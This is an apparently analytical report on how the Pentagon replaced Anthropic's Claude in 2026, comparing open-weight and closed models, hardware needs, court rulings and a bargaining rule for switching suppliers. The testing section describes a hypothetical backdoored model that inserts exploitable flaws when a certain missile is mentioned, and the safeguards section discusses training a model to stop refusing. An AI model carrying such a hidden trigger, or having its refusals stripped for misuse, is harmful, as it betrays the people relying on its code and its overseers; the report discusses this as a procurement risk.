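The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee made the security case against Chinese models in a joint report in November, after a seven-month investigation. Their chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen argued that models are even harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The committees also found that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

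Some common objections to Chinese AI are weaker for a downloaded model. A model on an isolated network can't send documents to Beijing, and its developer can't change it or switch it off. The main remaining risk is that the developer trained something harmful into the weights before publishing them. Even if an agency thought it could manage that risk, using a Chinese model would be politically difficult. The Pentagon would struggle to justify it after calling an American company a supply-chain risk, partly because that company might alter its model.

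### American models

Amazon (2026) released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion weights and works only with text. Amazon wrote its own licence for the model. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes the licence as more generous than its name suggests, though not open source, and reports that Artificial Analysis scored Ergo about a fifth lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

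Two other large American models came out in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, under a licence that lets many developers use it free but limits commercial use. The next day Reflection AI, a New York start-up, released the 501 billion weights of its model Beam. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, noted that neither matched the top Chinese models on a common test of agents, even by the companies' own scores.

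The chipmaker Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, the largest of which, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has about 500 billion weights. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, publishes the Inkling models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma models are smaller. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Meta released Glimmer, which has only 30 billion weights, under the same licence. OpenAI and Meta have kept their strongest models closed.

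The scores below come from Amazon's own tests. The first column covers professional work, the second private software tasks from Amazon's businesses, and the third very long tasks from the same collection.

| Model | Professional work | Software tasks | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (US, open-weight) | 86.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US, open-weight) | 88.4 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (US, open-weight) | 86.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 |
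| Beam (US, open-weight) | 81.9 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US, open-weight) | 78.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open-weight) | 89.0 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (US, closed) | 84.4 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US, closed) | 90.8 | 85.3 | 60.1 |

Amazon kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training, but the tasks come from Amazon's businesses and may suit its own model. Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported. The private results are therefore better evidence of the gap between open-weight and closed models than of Ergo's lead over Kimi.

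An agency that mainly needs help with reports and correspondence could probably use any of the top few American models, which score close to Claude on professional work. The scores may be close partly because the test has become too easy to separate good models. An agency that wants a model to run a long software project has no comparable American alternative, since even Ergo scored less than a third as much as Fable on very long tasks.

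Nemotron came last in every column, but in early October it was the most-used American open model on OpenRouter, where it ranked sixth and gpt-oss ranked 19th. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reported those rankings before Muse Spark Open and Ergo came out.

In February 2026, when Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, nobody could yet download Ergo, Inkling, Muse Spark Open or Beam. The Pentagon's threat to switch must therefore have rested mainly on rival closed models.

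### The agreements with Nvidia and Reflection AI

In early May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's security standards for cloud systems that hold classified data. Level 7 is for the most sensitive data. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had permission to operate on those networks.

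The Pentagon included Nvidia and Reflection to supply open-weight models. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said the department wanted "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary". Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron models for agents, according to TechSpot. Reflection had not released a model when it signed, and its spokeswoman called the deal a "shared understanding" and a "first step". Curry (2026) suggested in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that the Pentagon might get private early versions of Reflection's models.

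Nobody has publicly shown that either company's models were later used for classified work. The best sign that they might be is a product the software company Palantir launched in June for adapting Nemotron and running it on sensitive or classified government systems. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) describes what the product offers but names no agency using it.

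In September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he praised two closed models, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as replacements. The three main models on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, are also closed. The portal added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Reflection published Beam's weights only in mid-October, when the classified move was nearly complete, so Beam can't have contributed much to it unless the Pentagon had an early version.

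The Pentagon may have used open-weight models before any of these agreements. *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, a March 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, states that the department had already deployed dozens of them and so had plenty of options even if every big company refused to supply it. The essay gives no list or source for this. The number is plausible if it includes trials, because an office can download a model without signing a contract that outsiders would notice. But Michael described open-source supply in May as a new effort for the department, and Curry reports that Anthropic had been the only model developer with classified status. Even if the Pentagon had dozens of open-weight models, there is no evidence that any could do Claude's classified work.

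### What a government gains by holding the weights

A publisher can't withdraw or alter an agency's copy of an open-weight model, which is what the appeals court feared Anthropic might do to Claude. Having the copy already installed and tested also leaves the agency better off if any negotiation fails.

An agency can run an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection, and it needs no agreement with the developer beyond the licence. Closed models can also run on classified networks, as Claude did, but only if the developer agrees to supply them there.

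A government can also train an open-weight model further on its own examples, such as past intelligence reports, without giving them to a developer. Palantir's product records how an agency's staff use Nemotron and improves the model with those records. With enough good examples, a weaker model might match a stronger one on a narrow task. This is less likely on varied work, where past examples are a poor guide to the next request.

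Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that openness also improves security. Anyone can inspect an open model, but inspection helps less than it would with ordinary software. A programmer can find the instruction that deletes a file by reading a program's code, but can't tell what a model will do by reading the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up its weights.

### The hardware for a trillion-parameter model

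A parameter, in this context, is another name for a weight. Ergo has 1.1 trillion of them, and the memory they fill depends on the precision:

| Precision | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2,200 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1,100 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 550 GB |

Amazon labels the download with both an 8-bit and a 4-bit format, so the published version probably needs an amount of memory between the last two figures. A common server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB. At 8 bits per weight, Ergo would leave only 28 GB for everything else, including the text of each user's conversation, so the agency would need a second server or a lower precision.

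Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights (55 billion, or 5 per cent) for each token. This makes it much faster than a model that uses all its weights, but it still needs enough memory to hold them all, because the next token may use different ones.

Meta reports that Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The model uses 42 billion weights for each token, or 42 GB at one byte per weight. Each computer can read 1,200 GB a second, so if the two take turns working on each token, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. That would be fast enough for one analyst in a locked room but far too slow for GenAI.mil, which 1.3 million people used in its first five months.

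Agencies with many users therefore need a data centre, and classified work needs one with security clearance. They can rent one from a cloud company, but they then depend on another supplier. With Amazon's Ergo, that supplier could also be the model's developer. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, and it was unclear how easily customers could run it themselves at first. An agency might have the weights but find that they run best in Amazon's cloud.

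### Testing, safeguards and support

Before it relies on a downloaded model, an agency must check that the model is good enough for the work and doesn't do anything harmful. Checking for harmful behavior is harder. Suppose someone trained a model to write sound code unless the request mentions a certain type of missile, and then to add a flaw that an attacker could use. Testers who never mentioned the missile would find nothing wrong. They could try thousands of likely phrases, but they couldn't prove that no other phrase would trigger a flaw.

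The risk is probably lower with an American publisher, which the government can question, inspect and sue. But the agency still has to find out where the model came from. An American company could have built its product on Chinese weights, and the product might contain the same hidden behaviour.

Weak safeguards are a problem for some agencies, but others may want them. The safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* presents GLM-5.2's lack of refusals as a danger, which it is for the general public, but a military hacking unit may want a model that doesn't refuse. Refusals were one of the things that could make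 Claude awkward for the Pentagon. Muse Spark Open may refuse more often than GLM-5.2 because Meta gave it extra safety training, but an agency could train it to stop refusing.

Without the developer's safeguards, the agency has to keep its own staff from misusing the model. It can add a separate filter, such as Shieldstral, a small model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. It also has to record what people ask and assign someone to read the records. The change is smaller for an agency leaving Claude Gov, since Anthropic already couldn't see how the military used that version.

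An agency that downloads a model for free gets no technical support with it. It needs engineers who can install updates, find out why answers have become worse and repair the software around the model. It can buy this help from companies such as Palantir and Nvidia, which sell it for Nemotron. If a support provider later objects to the agency's work, it can stop helping, but the agency can keep running the model. That leaves the agency worse off, but much less so than losing the model would.

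### Dependence on future releases

A government's downloaded models become worse substitutes as closed models improve. Ergo was 177 days behind closed models in early December 2026. If American companies published no more open weights after it, the government's best American substitute would be 542 days behind a year later. A developer that expected this could refuse the government's terms more confidently each month.

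Meta's recent choices show how quickly the supply of open-weight models can change. Meta was once the best-known American publisher of open weights, through Llama, but then kept its new Muse Spark models closed. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, described as a partial return. Shortly before that, Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, without publishing its weights. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on its models, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that he still expects open models to dominate the industry. If Meta continues this way, it will give governments a useful substitute, but one that is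 deliberately weaker than its best model.

Nvidia and Amazon have more reason to keep publishing models. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computing, so both can earn money when customers run a free model. Reflection has no such business, so it must persuade customers to pay for models or services even though they can download Beam. In July more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build support for continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). An alliance can lobby against restrictions, but it can't require its members to publish their next model.

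Chinese competition also encourages American companies to publish model weights. Reflection, for example, marketed Beam as an alternative to the Chinese models that many American firms already use. The House committees report that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the US government would not lose any model it now uses, but American companies would face less pressure to release strong models for free. A broad American ban on Chinese models could have the same effect.

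The government could pay for open models itself. The House committees found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the date of their report. In Amazon's tests, Ergo did software tasks for $1.41 each, compared with $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so price may already be less of a problem than the committees thought.

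Public funding has been modest. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to open models for scientific research that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI would build. The Energy Department and the Pentagon have also signed up Reflection as a supplier, which may help it attract customers and investors. But Reflection's deal for computing power from SpaceX is worth $6.3 billion, 84 times the foundation's contribution. If private companies stopped publishing open models, a public programme to keep an American substitute near the frontier would need far more money than the foundation has committed.

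## How the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026

The Pentagon took just over seven months to stop using Claude, and replaced it mainly with closed models from Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic never dropped the limits that had started the dispute, and the government penalised the company for refusing. Two courts have disagreed about whether the government was allowed to do so.

### What each side stood to lose

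When the dispute became public in early 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran only on unclassified ones. The military used Claude mainly to summarise and sort intelligence, and did much of this work in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was deeply integrated into Maven. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, told the newspaper that Maven gives troops a single picture of the intelligence from many sensors.

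Officials knew that replacing Claude would be hard. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said there would have to be an "orderly replacement", because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. "Just behind" could mean slightly behind or simply behind. The second seems more likely, because the official was explaining why a quick replacement would be difficult. Government work requires security approval and adaptation as well as ability, so the remark doesn't show how the models would have compared on an ordinary test.

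Anthropic had little money at stake in the contract itself, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. The company's annual revenue at the time was about $14 billion, so the contract made up at most about 0.7 per cent of it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon had contracts with rival developers, but it had no second model ready on the networks where it most needed one.

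### The two limits

Talks over the limits on Claude's use began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

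In emails to Michael, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Pentagon officials replied that both limits had large grey areas and that they couldn't negotiate with a supplier over individual uses. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions only if the department called it in real time. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

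On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon could have quietly made an exception for Anthropic before then, but afterwards any exception would have contradicted Hegseth's public order.

### From the ultimatum to the last day

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on deadline day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

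The talks continued after these announcements. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here". Within days Michael said publicly that the talks were over. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

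| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury staff lose access to Claude | By 6 March | 7 |
| Marine Corps officer rules out Claude in Maven | 20 March | 21 |
| Pentagon is still testing rivals' models | 8 June | 101 |
| Michael puts the classified move at about 90 per cent | 10 September | 195 |
| Pentagon confirms that it has stopped using Claude | By 5 October | 220 |

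Civilian agencies dropped Claude fastest. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order. The health department announced it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies did not necessarily have a replacement ready, so their speed shows that they could do without Claude for a while, or that they felt they had to obey at once.

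The armed forces had less freedom to stop using Claude. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran and that the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready. Parts of the military moved away from it earlier. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* quotes a Marine colonel who said on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in Maven.

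Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. In May, the department reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google. More than three months after Hegseth's announcement, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

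Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), Prensa Libre's Spanish version of the BBC story, describes Maven as the system through which the department had used Claude to analyse intelligence.

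The BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, contradict Michael on Maven. They said the military had still been using Claude to analyse data the week before, according to Hronika.info, a Russian-language site that summarised the report. Both accounts could be partly true, since Michael may have meant that Maven's main functions had moved, while some units or contractors kept using Claude for particular tasks. But the word "all" doesn't fit that reading well, and he had reason to make the move sound complete, because he had led the failed negotiations and written the memo that justified the designation. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and those who had left the military may have had their information second-hand. It seems likely that some Claude work continued in or around Maven until the end of September.

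It is also unclear when the contracts ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled them after the March notice, but the government argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### What took the time

The technical swap was quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that taking out one model and installing another is simple, and the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that it takes minutes. The way the Pentagon used Claude also helped. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons. If the Pentagon had built agents that carried out long tasks with Claude, replacing them would probably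 have taken longer.

Security approval was slower. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. According to the court record, cloud companies and the department tested the security of each new version of Claude, gave it prompts that resembled real work, and compared its answers with set baselines and with human answers. Anthropic had also spent 18 months being vetted for its Top Secret facility clearance. A company that had not begun similar vetting could not have finished it during a six-month phase-out, so the plan depended on suppliers that had already done some of this work.

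Seven months for classified systems was fast by the Pentagon's own standards. Adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, an unclassified system, took almost nine months, though both suppliers were willing and no dispute held them up. In December 2025 officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini there. The dispute ended the plan for Claude, and Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August.

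Software that relied on Claude also had to change. Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. All of these had to be retested, and some had to be rewritten. Trade associations told the California court that their members also had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. But a narrow product could switch quickly. One of Anthropic's partners had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model by 26 March, less than a month after Trump's order.

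Finally, the Pentagon had to retrain people, and nobody has published how long that took or whether it is over. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected the early stages to carry a somewhat higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. People with the most elaborate ways of working with Claude would have the most to relearn.

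None of this fully explains why the Pentagon missed its deadline by more than a month. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that nobody had explained the delay. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems. That is plausible, since the last few uses of a model are often the hardest to replace. The lawsuits are a less likely cause. A preliminary injunction of 26 March blocked enforcement of some government measures against Anthropic, but it expressly allowed the Pentagon to switch suppliers.

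The Pentagon could also use Claude throughout the move. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition if the department wanted another supplier, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. In any case, Anthropic couldn't have switched off the copies already on military systems. The seven months therefore measure how long a planned replacement takes while the old model keeps running. A government that lost its model overnight would have had to go without a model for much of that time, or use a replacement before it had finished testing it.

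### How good the replacements are

The public evidence on quality is mostly opinion from people with an interest in the answer. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was relaying users' views and didn't mention a survey or test. A faster model also isn't necessarily more accurate, and accuracy is especially important when the output is an intelligence assessment.

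A model on a classified network stays the same until the department approves a new one, and the Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of Claude after ordering its removal. Maven's users may therefore have compared a recent ChatGPT with a Claude that was many months old. If so, their preference for ChatGPT is good evidence that they lost little by switching, but not that ChatGPT was better than the newer Claude they could have had.

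Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar probably knows more about Maven than anyone else who has spoken publicly. But Palantir, a military contractor, can sell Maven more easily if customers believe it works well with any model. His claim is also fairly modest, because operations can continue without interruption even if analysts take longer over each report or catch fewer errors.

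An unnamed official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes there produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This doesn't measure what the Pentagon lost by dropping Claude, because the official was comparing it with the GenAI.mil portal, which had never offered Claude. The official also blamed the portal's restrictions, which prevented users from building agents, connecting other software to the models or using them inside their email. ChatGPT at home might have beaten GenAI.mil by almost as much. The remark suggests that how an agency sets up a model can matter more than which model it buys.

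The Pentagon praised Claude before the dispute, though it later called Anthropic a threat. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". An Anthropic employee told the court that government customers had given only positive feedback, apart from the argument over limits. This makes it less likely that the Pentagon left because Claude performed poorly, but it doesn't prove that rival models were worse by September. AI models had improved a great deal by then, and a gap that worried officials in February could have closed before the move was finished.

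Nobody has published measurements comparing Claude with its replacements on military work. The Pentagon probably has some of the data for such a comparison, because its approval process includes tests on realistic prompts. Until it releases that data, outsiders can conclude only that the new models were good enough for the military to keep working. User satisfaction can't show how the models compare if Kahn is right about automation bias, because people who miss a new model's mistakes will be happy with it.

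### Why Anthropic did not give way

The Pentagon carried out its threat to leave, so the threat was credible in at least one sense, but it didn't win the concession, apparently because Anthropic would rather lose the customer than accept its terms. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and it acted accordingly. It had already given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, perhaps partly because the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals. The public record doesn't show how much of this was due to that pressure and how much to Anthropic's own wish to keep the work.

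The Pentagon still depends on AI developers, since its main replacements for Claude were also closed models. OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its agreement after a backlash. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks, so it would not have to start from nothing if it fell out with one of them.

Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic little, but the government added a much larger penalty. Before the ultimatum, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mainly through the loss of defence contractors and related customers. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum average annual revenue. Anthropic had an obvious reason to estimate high,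 but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

Officials may have added the penalty because they realised that losing government business wouldn't be enough to change Anthropic's position, or because they wanted to discourage other companies from refusing. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, favoured the second explanation and found that they had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. Either way, the case is weak evidence of what the threat to switch can do alone, because Anthropic never faced that threat without the penalty. But since the two together didn't change Anthropic's position, the threat to switch probably wouldn't have done so by itself.

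The government later weakened the incentive its penalty was meant to create. A threat gives a company a reason to comply only if complying will avert the harm. In February, Hegseth let Anthropic choose between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being penalized. But in the litigation, the government argued that the company might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the terms. Anthropic couldn't have known this in February, but another company facing the same ultimatum now might reasonably question whether complying would protect it.

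Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Michael sent his "very close" email, and the government discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Lin treated both as signs that the government didn't really fear sabotage. They also suggest that some officials still valued Anthropic's models.

### The right to stop buying and the power to punish

Neither side disputes that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Amodei had publicly accepted this before the deadline. The department could have ended the relationship through its ordinary purchasing rules. The law blog Notice & Comment noted that the department instead used a rarely invoked supply-chain law. The department actually relied on two such laws, which is why two courts have ruled.

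Lin's court considered a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. On 27 August Lin ruled that a company that openly insists on contract terms doesn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had to show that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no evidence that he had considered any.

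She called Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, a "secondary boycott" and found that no part of the law authorised it. Her ruling struck down the designation under the 2010 law and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but left them free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

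The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that the designation kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, but not on other work. Microsoft, for example, kept offering Claude to its customers outside the Pentagon.

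On 25 September the appeals court upheld this second designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges rejected the retaliation claim and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

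The worry about constrained models is a good reason for a military to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for a formal finding against the company, because the Pentagon can avoid the problem by not buying the model. The majority's best answer is that ending one contract would not stop contractors from bringing Claude back into military systems inside their own products, whereas a designation would. But the department could also have prohibited this in its contracts with them, without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

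Under the two rulings, the government can keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including the parts that contractors supply, but it can't order those contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. That is more than the power to stop buying from Anthropic, but less than Hegseth claimed in February. If the September ruling stands, a company that refuses a defence department's terms risks losing its sales to defence contractors as well as the contract in dispute. For a company that depends on those sales, this risk could be a much stronger reason to accept the terms than the existence of a rival model.

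On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision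 when Morse wrote on 20 November. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again.

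## How wide a capability gap makes the threat to switch empty

A threat to switch is empty if the government would lose more by using the substitute than by accepting the company's terms. For routine work the threat may never be empty, because a model a year behind can often still do the job. For cyber defence, a lag of two or three months might be enough to make it empty. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that US officials wanted it within weeks of the Pentagon designating the company a supply-chain risk. But by July a rival had passed Anthropic on at least one important test.

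### A rule for when switching pays

Suppose a company's terms cost a government T units of value a year. This covers the work the terms forbid, the time officials spend arguing over unclear cases, and whatever the government thinks it loses by letting a supplier make rules for it. A substitute without those terms is worth L units a year less, and moving to it has a one-off switching cost of S. Over N years, staying costs T × N and switching costs L × N + S. Switching therefore pays when

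L < T − S/N.

The right-hand side is the widest gap the government can tolerate. The rule is an illustration, not a finding from bargaining research, and the numbers used with it here are invented.

If the terms cost 10 a year and switching costs 6, the government can tolerate a gap of 7 over two years, because the switching cost averages 3 a year. Over one year, it can tolerate a gap of 4. Over six months, the switching cost is equivalent to 12 a year and the tolerable gap is −2, so even an equal model would not justify leaving. The government would have to use an equal model for more than seven months to recover the switching cost.

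N is the time the government expects to stay with the new supplier, which may be much longer than the life of one model. An agency that moves to a rival and then adopts each of its new versions avoids repeating the full switching cost. If the agency instead moves to an open-weight model whose publisher then stops releasing new ones, it may have to switch again within a year or so, and even a small capability gap could then make the threat to switch empty.

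A company can use the same rule to work out how much it can demand. The government stays as long as the company's terms cost it less than L + S/N a year. With a gap (L) of 7, a switching cost (S) of 6 and two years of use (N), that limit is 10. If the company releases a better model and the gap grows to 15, the limit rises to 18, and the company can add restrictions up to that point. If the government keeps a second model tested, which cuts the switching cost from 6 to 2, the limit falls by 2.

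The same terms can burden one agency heavily and another not at all. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an administration official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. The official explained that the Department of Energy doesn't care about the company's limits on military use, because it is worried about a Chinese attack on the power grid. For such an agency T is close to zero, so it should leave only for a model that is enough better to justify moving. It can't credibly threaten to leave over limits that don't affect it, even if the Pentagon can.

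The rule leaves out price, but a government can add any yearly saving from a cheaper substitute to the right-hand side. Estimating L is harder, because the government has to do it before it has used the substitute for its own work. Even if switching would be worthwhile, the company may still refuse to change its terms, as Anthropic did.

### Turning months into lost value

Researchers measure the capability gap in months or test points, but the rule needs it in units of value. The conversion depends on how much value the work loses for each month of lag. Take the government that can tolerate a gap of 7 a year:

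| Work | Value lost per year for each month of lag | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| Routine documents, which the substitute already handles well | 0 | No limit |
| Long software projects | 1 | 7 months |
| Defending networks against a well-equipped opponent | 3 | Just over 2 months |

In 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly three to seven months behind the frontier. On these invented figures, a government could credibly threaten to move its document work to one of them, and probably its software projects too, but its threat to move network defence would be empty. Since one agency may do all three kinds of work, it could have a strong bargaining position on only part of its contract.

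Routine documents lose nothing because they need only a fixed level of skill. Once a model can translate a customs form accurately, a better model adds almost nothing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains scores that show how much this matters. CAISI judged that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier, but its distance from the best American models varied enormously from test to test:

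| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Advanced high school maths | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Writing attacks on known software flaws | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The science and maths questions are too easy to separate good models, so an agency whose work is no harder than those questions would lose little by using GLM-5.2. The loss would be large for an agency that needs to move old programs into a modern language.

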